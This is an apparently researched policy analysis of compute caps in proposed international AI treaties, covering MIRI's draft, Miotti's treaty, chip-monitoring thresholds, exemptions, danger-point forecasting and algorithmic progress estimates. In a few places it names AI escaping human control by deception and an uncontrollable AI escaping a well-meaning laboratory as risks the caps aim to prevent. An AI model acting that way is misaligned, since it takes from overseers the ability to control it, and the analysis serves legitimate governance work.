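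Better methods close some of that gap. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent rate is faster. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect in one to two years. After two years at the threefold rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, nearly three times DeepSeek-V3's compute. So a cap set a little below DeepSeek-V3's compute during the negotiations could allow a better model than DeepSeek-V3 by the time it took effect.

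The last reason is that setting the cap too high is worse than setting it too low. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The parties can later raise a cap that proves too low if the United States and China both agree, but they may not be able to undo the creation of an uncontrollable AI. The analogy understates the downside of braking, though. MIRI itself says that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", and a reader who thinks the cliff is probably very distant will give that loss more weight.

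MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, but would accept somewhat better models than today's if it knew they were safe. Because it doesn't know how much better they could safely be, it recommends staying below the frontier. Someone mainly worried about job losses might want a cap so low that nobody ever trains a model better than the best existing one, since even small improvements could put people out of work. For now, the two aims lead to much the same rule.

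### How existing models stay in use

Under the MIRI draft, companies may keep running the models they already have, including existing versions of ChatGPT, and owners do not have to share their models with other countries. Because running models is still allowed, inspectors have to distinguish it from training. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, because training, at least with 2025 methods, moves much more data between chips than running a model does.

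Any further training of an existing model counts as post-training, so the limit of 10^23 FLOP applies. That is about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's original compute:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 450 billion tokens

This is more text than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so owners could add recent information to an old model or adapt it to a particular job. They could not repeat the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. The allowance is smaller for models with more active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so its owner could train it on only about 41 billion more tokens.

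The limit applies to each post-training run, and the draft has no rule on whether successive runs on the same model add up. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would together come close to the cap for a new model. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones, since every run above 10^22 needs their written consent. But a developer could split the work into runs just below 10^22, which need no consent. A cumulative limit for each model would prevent this, although inspectors would then have to track every model's history.

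Letting old models run is safe only if none of them is dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. If a model could do AI research by itself, the agreement would also have to control what people ask it to do, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. MIRI wants to stop early partly for this reason. The judgement about existing models is now more than a year old, and it would also have to be true of every model finished before the agreement takes effect.

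The right to keep old models may also cause a rush to train models before the deadline. A developer that expects the agreement has a strong reason to finish its largest possible training run by then, because it could use the resulting model for as long as the agreement lasts. A ban on use, like the one in Miotti's treaty, removes this incentive, but it also takes away services that about a billion people use. Freezing new large runs during the negotiations might limit the rush with less disruption.

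### What 16 chips can do

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters to fit the training lines, assuming that the chips work in 8-bit numbers and achieve 50% of their peak speed. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations per second and roughly twice that in 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them can perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate, the chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and the cap of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At the 23% of 8-bit peak speed that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-V3's training, the same chips would need 16 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^24.

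The next table repeats the calculation for other clusters. The last column shows how soon after the agreement takes effect Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered every cluster of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
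| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

A limit of sixteen unmonitored chips protects the cap on new models well, but it protects the limit on post-training existing models much less. Someone with sixteen chips could download an open-weight model and use up the post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Doing this without approval would be illegal from the eighth day, but inspectors would have no routine way to detect it.

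Scher and colleagues set the lower training threshold at 10^22 because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. By supervising runs above 10^22, the technical body can also see what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute and tell whether methods are still improving despite the agreement.

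### Approved methods and exemptions

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors check the code before a run starts. MIRI expects the list to consist of methods that existed before the agreement. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would therefore stop the run, and the method would be evidence of illegal research.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that without these restrictions, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink to a third of its size each year. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and about two after the next, and the authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come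 in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to accept, because they limit what scientists may study and publish. But they also make a fixed cap far more plausible. If methods kept improving at the old rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would soon stop being cautious, but restrictions that worked could keep it cautious for a long time.

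The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities its director considers safe. An exemption can allow a supervised run above 10^24 or make approval the default for a smaller run. The United States and China can each veto any exemption. Each can also block an ordinary run above 10^22 in any member country, because both countries' inspectors must approve it. Either government could use this power to hold back a rival's companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

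*Article IV*, a version of the same rules on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient toward developers. If the international agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can ask for more time. Exemptions need a two-thirds vote of the governing council. These rules would stop one government from blocking harmless work, but a dangerous run could start because the agency was too short of staff to respond in time.

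### Regulators draw their lines far higher

A reader of MIRI's explanation warned that governments might dismiss the cap as extreme. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher, and California's threshold for a "frontier model" is a hundred times higher. The reader suspected that regulators had chosen those thresholds for political reasons. MIRI replied that its post had focused on the safety analysis.

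That is a reasonable reply, because the official thresholds only trigger extra duties. Neither government concluded that models below its threshold would stay safe regardless of future methods, and the EU's lighter duties already cover models the size of DeepSeek-V3.

The objection does have political force, because a government that asks only for reports at 10^26 FLOP would have to explain why it now wants a ban at a hundredth of that. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet. They propose building up to the ban in stages, starting with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information between the United States and China, followed by advance notice of large training runs.

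### Would the owners of old models gain a lasting monopoly?

Mowshowitz objects that a ban at 10^25 might give existing models a permanent monopoly. This objection applies more strongly to the MIRI draft. A newcomer could normally catch up by finding better methods, but the draft restricts research as well as compute, and Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last for decades if necessary.

A ban below existing models would not create a strict monopoly, because several companies had models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025 and could still compete on price and service. Many models above 10^24 FLOP are open-weight, so a newcomer could build a business on one without training anything large. But the strongest models are mostly closed, and their owners could raise prices without fearing that somebody would train a better one. Governments might have to regulate those prices, as they do for electricity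 networks.

Countries would have this advantage too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the costs of their plan, but if American companies kept Grok 4 and GPT-5 while nobody could train a larger model, the agreement would preserve part of that lead. China might refuse to sign for this reason, or make its signature conditional on access to American models, which the draft gives it no right to.

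Miotti's treaty treats owners and newcomers equally by banning everyone's large models. This is fairer, but it gives the leading companies a strong reason to fight the treaty, and people who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep it. The MIRI draft would probably be easier to enforce and pass, but it would reward the companies whose race it is meant to stop. Governments could reduce that reward by requiring owners to license their models on equal terms to all member countries.

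### Can inspectors find a small run?

Breaking a lower cap takes fewer chips, so violations are harder to detect. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips doing a 10^26 FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing a 10^24 FLOP run. It gave this little weight, though it concedes that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, partly from satellite images and electricity use. To find smaller clusters, authorities would rely on sales records, interviews, inspections and informants. Chips sold on the black market are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues estimate smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even the low end of that range would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips.

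The registration schedule could let some clusters reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP before authorities find them. Authorities register clusters of 1,000 chips by day 10, just before such a cluster could complete a run of that size, and the deadlines for clusters of 100 and 16 chips also fall just before they could do so. But a hidden cluster of 900 chips falls into the next group, so authorities might not find it until day 100. It could reach the cap in 13 days and complete seven such runs by day 100. The draft's main text is also more ambitious than the schedule, because it gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips.

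A low cap will probably be violated more often, but each violation matters less. If models like DeepSeek-V3 are harmless, a cheater who goes slightly over the cap to train another one breaks the agreement without endangering anyone. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would have to run for more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives inspectors and informants many more chances to find it. If the cap were at the frontier, even a small violation would create a model more powerful than any that people have tested.

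The unmonitored limit of 16 chips is harder to justify than the cap. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need a thousand years to repeat Grok 4's training. Anyone who thinks models of that size are safe could allow much larger unmonitored clusters and avoid many inspections. The small limit makes sense only if a run of 10^24 FLOP might become dangerous, or if modest further training could make old models dangerous.

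### What if 10^24 is still too high?

Another reader of MIRI's post argued that a superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day. No government could prevent every run of that size, so the reader thought drafters should start from what governments can enforce and avoid any plan that depends on stopping such small runs.

The reader offered 10^20 only as a possibility, and nobody has built anything close to a superintelligence with so little compute. If that much is enough, though, someone could build one under any enforceable compute cap, including one at 10^26. Inspectors could not enforce a cap of 10^20, so the only remaining protection would be to keep people from discovering the method, which MIRI's research restrictions try to do. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on compute alone, and it has little bearing on whether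 10^24 is a better cap than 10^26.

Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warn that further advances could make it less effective. They wrote that a year ago, and governments that adopted the draft today would be taking a larger gamble at 10^24 FLOP than the one MIRI described, because better methods would be available at the start.

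### Should one international project be exempt?

Some supporters of a low cap would let a single international laboratory exceed it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a highly secure institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI and would share the benefits among its members. In *Taking control*, Miotti exempts this laboratory from the proposed ban above 10^24 FLOP. The 2023 treaty text has no such exemption, but it calls for states to negotiate the creation of an agency that would research powerful AI and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence of safety.

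A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online discussion of the treaty, called the exemption for an international laboratory a very bad idea. The commenter argued that if exceeding the compute limit is safe, countries will want to do it for their own important projects, and if nobody can be sure it is safe, the laboratory should not do it either, because an uncontrollable AI would escape from a well-meaning institution as easily as from a company. The commenter also thought people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but would not accept that something was too dangerous for them and fine for somebody else.

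The danger might depend on how carefully people work as well as on the amount of compute, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. A laboratory without competitors could train its models in small steps, test each one for months and stop when something looked wrong, while a company in a race might skip the tests. There could then be a range of compute where a careful laboratory is safe enough and a hurried company is not, and the exemption would make sense within that range.

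Nobody knows whether such a range exists or where it ends. People who believe, as MIRI does, that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence will expect careful work to help only up to some unknown point, so they have little reason to let any laboratory exceed the cap. Miotti would let the project proceed only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. This condition makes the exemption much less risky but also much smaller, because the laboratory would have to obey the cap like everyone else until that evidence existed.

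The MIRI draft creates no exempt laboratory at the start. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, along with years of successful research on controlling AI. Their exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars are easier to defend, because a large model built for one narrow task is less likely to become a general superintelligence. The broader exemption for other activities the director considers safe revives the first half of the dilemma, since every government with an important project could apply for it. The American and Chinese vetoes would then be the main protection against a growing list of exceptions, unless the two countries agreed to approve each other's projects.

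## Can a line be put where danger is estimated to begin?

Most of the caps described so far are based on existing models. A drafter could instead start from the harm that a treaty should prevent, identify the ability that would let someone cause it, and estimate the training compute at which models acquire that ability. For a biological attack, the harm might be an amateur releasing a dangerous virus, and the ability might be guiding that person through the laboratory work. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more could do this well enough, the cap would be set at that level or somewhat lower.

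Biden's 2023 order covered the first two steps. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) listed three abilities that would make a general model a serious risk: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. But it used the same figure, 10^26 FLOP, for all three and did not estimate the compute at which any of them appears.

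### Weak links between compute and harm

The harm a model can do depends partly on the world outside it. Heim and Koessler mention the number and skill of malicious actors, how well institutions can respond, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. A model that can break an encryption method is very dangerous while banks rely on that method and much less so once they have replaced it. The point where danger begins can therefore rise or fall even if the models stay the same.

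A model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best public set-up for the same model scored 62%, with no change in training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. They suggest that regulators could leave a buffer of about one order of magnitude, so if danger were estimated to begin at 10^27 FLOP, the line would go at 10^26.

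Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early GPT-3 models, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved sharply. Critics reply that these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If only exact answers count, a model whose answers get steadily closer still scores zero until they are correct.

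The critics' explanation is only partly reassuring for a treaty. A weapon recipe with one wrong step may also fail completely, so the harm could appear suddenly even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. But testers could get some warning by measuring the skill on each step separately.

### From prediction error to human-like text

Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, or prediction error, so forecasters have to connect that error to something people care about. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) did this by asking how much of a model's output an expert would have to read to tell it apart from human work.

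They illustrate the idea with chess. Imagine that a grandmaster would need 250 moves to tell a machine imitating a grandmaster from a real one. Most games end before then, so the machine must play about as well as a grandmaster. Similarly, if experts cannot distinguish a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model can presumably do much of a scientist's work.

Human text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The amount by which a real model's loss exceeds this minimum measures how much evidence each token gives a judge that a machine wrote the text. Roughly:

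tokens the judge must read ≈ slowdown × evidence required ÷ excess loss

The evidence required is about 2.2 for a judge who wants to be 90% sure. The slowdown is how many times more text a human expert needs than a perfect statistical judge.

This method is extremely sensitive to its inputs. In the scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu use, excess loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.15, so doubling the length of text that passes for human takes about 90 times as much compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 3 million times as much.

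Nobody had measured the slowdown or knew how long the text would have to be. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turned the method into a forecast, took both values from a poll of Epoch's own staff. The central guess for the slowdown was 53, with a 15% chance that it was below 10 and a 15% chance that it was above 290. The compute required differs by a factor of more than a billion between the two ends of that range. The staff's range for the length was wider, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

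The method also gives the wrong kind of bound for a cap. A treaty body needs to know how much compute would probably not be enough to train a transformative model, meaning one able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The method instead estimates an amount that would probably be enough. Barnett and Besiroglu describe this result as a soft upper bound, because a model can be very good at a task without doing it the way people do, as when a program wins at Go with moves no human would play. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, stressed that the result is not a forecast of when models will become transformative.

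Epoch AI tried to correct for this by moving its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It reduced each estimate's distance from 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original value, so 10^32 became 10^30. That adjustment is reasonable for an illustrative forecast but hardly a sufficient basis for a government ban. The resulting dates for transformative AI were also very spread out, with a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084.

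Barnett and Besiroglu hadn't tested the method, but they proposed ways to do so. Volunteers could read text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, which would give a measured value for the slowdown. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go and compare its estimates with the compute developers actually needed. Such tests would narrow the range, but the method would still estimate the compute needed to transform the economy, and a model could help with a biological attack long before it could do that.

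### Predicting test scores and longer tasks

Forecasters can relate compute directly to test scores without relying on the theory. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting scores on 38 models, fitting a curve to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. Predictions made directly from training compute had a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best method used release date to predict a measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict the score, with an error of about 8 points.

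Release dates are probably better predictors than training compute because they also reflect improvements in methods. Pimpale and colleagues had another reason to use dates, which was that developers no longer published the compute of most frontier models. A treaty cannot cap release dates, so it has to use compute, even though it is the weaker predictor.

Their forecasts for the two tests closest to the harms in question had wide ranges. They expected AI agents to score 90% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, in the same month, but with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would increase by a factor of 125 over the three years of the first range and by a factor of more than 100,000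 over the nearly eight years of the second.

Another approach uses the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examined two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose developers each used nearly the same methods across model sizes. Task length rose fairly smoothly with training compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range, and a single slope shared by both families explained 91% of the remaining variation.

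This is encouraging for a treaty drafter, who could choose a task length considered dangerous, such as a month of research, and read the corresponding compute off the line. However, the line is based on only two model families and bends slightly downwards at the top. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cap at 10^27 FLOP would require extending the line well past the data.

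The drafter would also have to decide how reliable a model must be to count as dangerous. Whitfill and colleagues counted a task as within reach if a model succeeded half the time, and found that 80% reliability comes considerably later. An attacker who can try a hundred times can use a much less reliable model than a company replacing its engineers can.

### How much compute would automate AI research?

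Many people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to begin when AI can do AI research, because each generation of models could then help build a better one. Early estimates of the compute needed to reach that point used the human brain as a guide. Barnett and Besiroglu note that the best-known estimate, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, combined six biological comparisons and spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude.

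Newer models start from AI's measured performance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to the point where AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then works out the "effective compute" needed, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Its developers acknowledge that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

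Changing one of those guesses can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, offers a simpler model with 8 inputs instead of 33. It assumes that the share of research tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. METR estimated the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026.

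Under the model's assumptions, raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Raising it from 50% to 99% on the same curve takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly Grok 4's level, could do half the tasks, and methods stayed the same, 99% automation would need between 5 × 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP. METR's forecast of 2032 therefore assumes that methods will improve enormously.

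Choosing a different danger level changes the answer just as much. At 90% automation, the same staff could put ten times as much work into each task that still needed a person, and some governments might already consider that too dangerous. Under METR's assumptions, going from 50% to 90% takes between 27 and 10,000 times as much effective compute.

Tom Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy estimated a gap of about 10,000 times between AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do nearly all of them. METR's curve gives about 8,000 times for a similar jump in AI research tasks, but only with its most optimistic setting. All these figures are in effective compute, so a drafter would have to convert them into real FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates of the yearly gain from better methods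 could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten.

It is also unclear how dangerous automated research would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The general forecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So even people who agreed on what AI could do, and on how much compute that took, could disagree about whether it called for a ban.

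The drawback of waiting for clearer evidence is that an acceleration in AI progress becomes visible only after a model has the new abilities, as METR (2026) points out in a later analysis.

### What existing models have shown

Tests of finished models avoid most of these forecasting problems. If developers find that a model is harmless in one ability and a larger model isn't, the danger point for that ability probably lies between them. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP might already be showing warning signs. A year later, developers reported on three models whose compute outsiders have estimated.

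| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | What the developer found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | about 5 × 10^24 | Below OpenAI's "High" risk level for biology and cyber operations, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as harmful as possible |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | about 6 × 10^25 | OpenAI treated it as "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
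| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | probably above 10^26, possibly as low as 5 × 10^25 | Anthropic could not rule out that it would substantially help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons |

Taken at face value, these findings put the danger point for biology between 5 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP with 2025 methods. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls inside that range, although nobody chose it for that reason.

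The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own standard and graded their own models. "Could not rule out" means the tests were inconclusive, which is a good reason for safeguards but does not show that the model is dangerous. GPT-5 also differs from gpt-oss-120B in more than compute, so a model halfway between them in size might fall on either side of the line.

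The table gives no danger point for cyber operations because none of its findings puts a model above a dangerous level in that area. If an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet, attackers who learned of it could exploit it until banks and governments switched to another method.

In 2025 MIRI wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". If the relevant sense included attacks on computer systems, a model's discovery of such a weakness in cryptography would make that view out of date. But MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence, and the discovery would not show that a model could build a superintelligence or escape human control. It would still be a reason to reconsider MIRI's judgement, since a model that good at mathematics would probably also be useful in AI research.

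The discovery would help a drafter choose a threshold only if the developer told a treaty body how much compute it used to train the model. With that figure and the results of the developer's smaller models on the same problems, the parties could estimate fairly directly how much training compute makes a model dangerous in cyber operations.

### A separate line for biology

In its 2023 order, the Executive Office of the President set one line by type of danger. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general line, if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses. A specialised model uses no compute on unrelated subjects, so it could plausibly become dangerous with far less compute than a general one.

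The order gave no calculation for this figure either. It also told the Department of Defense to commission a study of how AI models trained on biological data could increase the risk of an attack, so the government set the figure before it had the study's analysis.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute line for biology makes sense. Researchers have established few scaling laws for biological models, and data quality matters more for them than for general models. Specialised tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a line low enough to catch them could cover many laboratories. A line at 10^23 FLOP did not have this problem at first, since as of July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of only one model that outsiders had estimated to be over it.

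Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the most famous biological tool, used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The threshold therefore covers only unusually large biological models, and it is unclear whether those are the dangerous ones.

The word "primarily" also leaves a gap. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and spend a fifth of it on genetic sequences. That would be 10^25 FLOP of biological training, a hundred times the special line, but the special line wouldn't apply because most of the data was about something else, and the model's total compute would fall below the general line. A better rule would count the compute spent on biological data in any model, or restrict access to the most dangerous data directly.

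Even so, the principle of setting a separate line for each danger seems sound. A single line for all dangers has to be low enough to catch the dangerous ability that appears first, so it also restricts many models that cannot do that particular harm. Separate lines could each follow the evidence about one danger more closely, but inspectors would have to check what data a developer used as well as how much compute.

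### Choosing a cap without knowing the danger point

A government that cannot find the danger point can still estimate how likely it is to fall in different ranges and choose a cap accordingly. Suppose the danger point is somewhere between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, and is equally likely to fall in each of the five factors of ten. A cap at 10^26 would then have a 20% chance of being above the danger point, and a cap at 10^27 would have a 40% chance.

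The result depends heavily on the range. The table gives the probability that each cap is too high under four assumptions.

| Assumed range of the danger point (FLOP) | Cap at 10^24 | Cap at 10^25 | Cap at 10^26 | Cap at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^30 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 10^24 to 10^28 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 10^27 to 10^32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^20 to 10^30 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

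Evidence from existing models can change these figures quickly. If thorough tests showed that Grok 4 was harmless at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even after the best available post-training, the parties could rule out that danger begins below that level with current methods. In the first row, the probability that a cap at 10^27 is too high would fall from 40% to 9%. Good tests of existing models may therefore help negotiators more than another long-range forecast.

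The parties also have to compare how bad the two errors would be. Raising the cap from 10^25 to 10^26 in the first row adds 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster and gives an 80% chance that the world can safely use models trained with up to ten times as much compute. The increase is worthwhile only if a disaster would be less than four times as bad as going without those models. For the next step, from 10^26 to 10^27, the limit is three times, because the chance of safe use drops to 60%.

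Someone who thinks the disaster could be human extinction will set the ratio far above four and keep the cap at 10^25, the bottom of the assumed range, almost regardless of the range's upper end. Someone mainly worried about a serious but recoverable cyberattack might set the ratio at 2.5 and accept a cap of 10^27.

Nobody can be certain that the danger point is above 10^25. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that it lies between 10^24 and 10^25, and almost no chance that it is lower. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 would then be worthwhile if a disaster were less than about a thousand times as bad as losing the larger models. If the chance is 1%, that threshold falls to about a hundred times. A government that considers a disaster 500 times as bad would therefore choose the higher cap if the chance is 0.1% and the lower cap if it is 1%, but no existing forecasting method can distinguish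 between those two probabilities.

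## How quickly do smaller training runs catch up with the reference models?

Any judgement that a reference model is harmless, or that danger begins at some number of FLOP, holds only for the training methods of its time. The faster those methods improve, the sooner a compute threshold stops marking the level of risk its drafters intended.

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly rate. At a threefold rate, a developer needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same level of capability. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that at a tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho thinks cleaner and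 partly machine-written training text explains a large part of the gain.

### The historical estimate

The threefold figure MIRI uses comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. The results measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

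Newer models predict text better partly because they are larger and have read more. To separate this from better methods, Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law:

prediction error ≈ A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

The effective numbers are the real ones multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, so a parameter in a 2023 model counts for more than one in a 2012 model. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation and chose one that accurately predicted results they had left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, usually rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

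The estimate covers only the first large training run, so it misses all progress in post-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI describes a criticism by Parker Whitfill, who showed that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, if the developers with the best methods also tend to train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the effect of their methods to compute, and the estimate is too low. If they tend to train smaller models, the estimate is too high, and the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of it. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate unchanged but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

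### Why newer estimates are higher and further apart

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much compute alone improves a model, because Meta trained the models within each generation in the same way. Any improvement over time that compute doesn't explain should then come from better methods.

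When MIRI explained its 10^24 cap, it promised newer figures. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, published them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model that did. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used data on 809 models to separate progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. The most recent estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is a weighted average of four older ones.

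| Source | Period of the data | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted average); best guess 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold, shared progress only | Not given |
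| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Recent years | 10-fold, including post-training | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mixed | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Tadepalli's figure is low mainly because one of its four estimates covers only gains that do not depend on the size of the training run, about 9% a year. The figure is also a poor guide for a training cap because half its weight is on the falling cost of running a model, which affects how many copies a company can afford to run but not what the cap allows.

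Most of the remaining disagreement is about which kind of progress to measure. Scher measured catch-up, or how soon someone reproduces a known ability with less compute. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on a leader's outputs. For a cap set below the training compute of existing models, catch-up is the right measure at first, since the worry is that a small legal run will match a large old one. Once legal models equal the best old ones, developers will have no stronger models to copy, and progress will probably slow.

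The higher figures also come from noisier data. In Scher's steepest trend, the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. That trend starts with Grok-3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched with much less compute about a week later, too soon for better methods to explain the difference. A critic argued that results like this suggest the method is unreliable. When Scher repeated the analysis without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. Newer models may also have been trained more for well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

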